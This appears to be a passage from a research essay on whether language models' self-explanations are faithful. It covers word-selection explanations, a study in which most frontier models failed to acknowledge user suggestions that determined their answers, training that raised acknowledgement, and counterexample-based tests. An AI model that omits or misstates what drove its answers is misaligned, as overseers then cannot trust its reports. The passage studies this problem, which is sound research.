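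The number of words allowed matters for language models too. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models on explanations built from the single most influential word in each text. One word can't include both the adjective and the sentence that makes it relevant in reviews like those with reversed adjectives. Selections can also be too long. In *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), a model asked to highlight the relevant parts of documents marked more than half of the text in 81% of cases on one collection and 70% on another. Selections that long are less likely to leave out a switch, but they explain very little.

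The closest recent parallel to the missing sentence comes from *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026), in which eleven frontier models received questions along with a user's suggested answer. A suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of four runs without it. Nine of the models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. These models were reporting on a whole piece of information rather than selecting words, but most of them, like Llama 3, left out something that had determined their answer.

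The omission doesn't seem inevitable. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers after correcting the final statement in each to match the result of the removal test. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where 0.50 is chance.

Their removal test changes something that the explanation may have left out, and the same idea works for selected words. Oosterhuis and colleagues require a selection to depend only on the values it shows, and they note that a single counterexample proves that a selector breaks this rule. The review with "resplendent" and "hollow" is a counterexample, because changing only the unselected second sentence made Llama 3 select a different word. This check requires no weight or trained classifier, and it works however rare the selection is.

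Finding no counterexample proves little unless we can rule out every possible one, and the rule also forbids changes in selection that reveal nothing about the label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to existing tests of language models' explanations because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. A selection may therefore change by chance here too, so each version of a review would need several runs.
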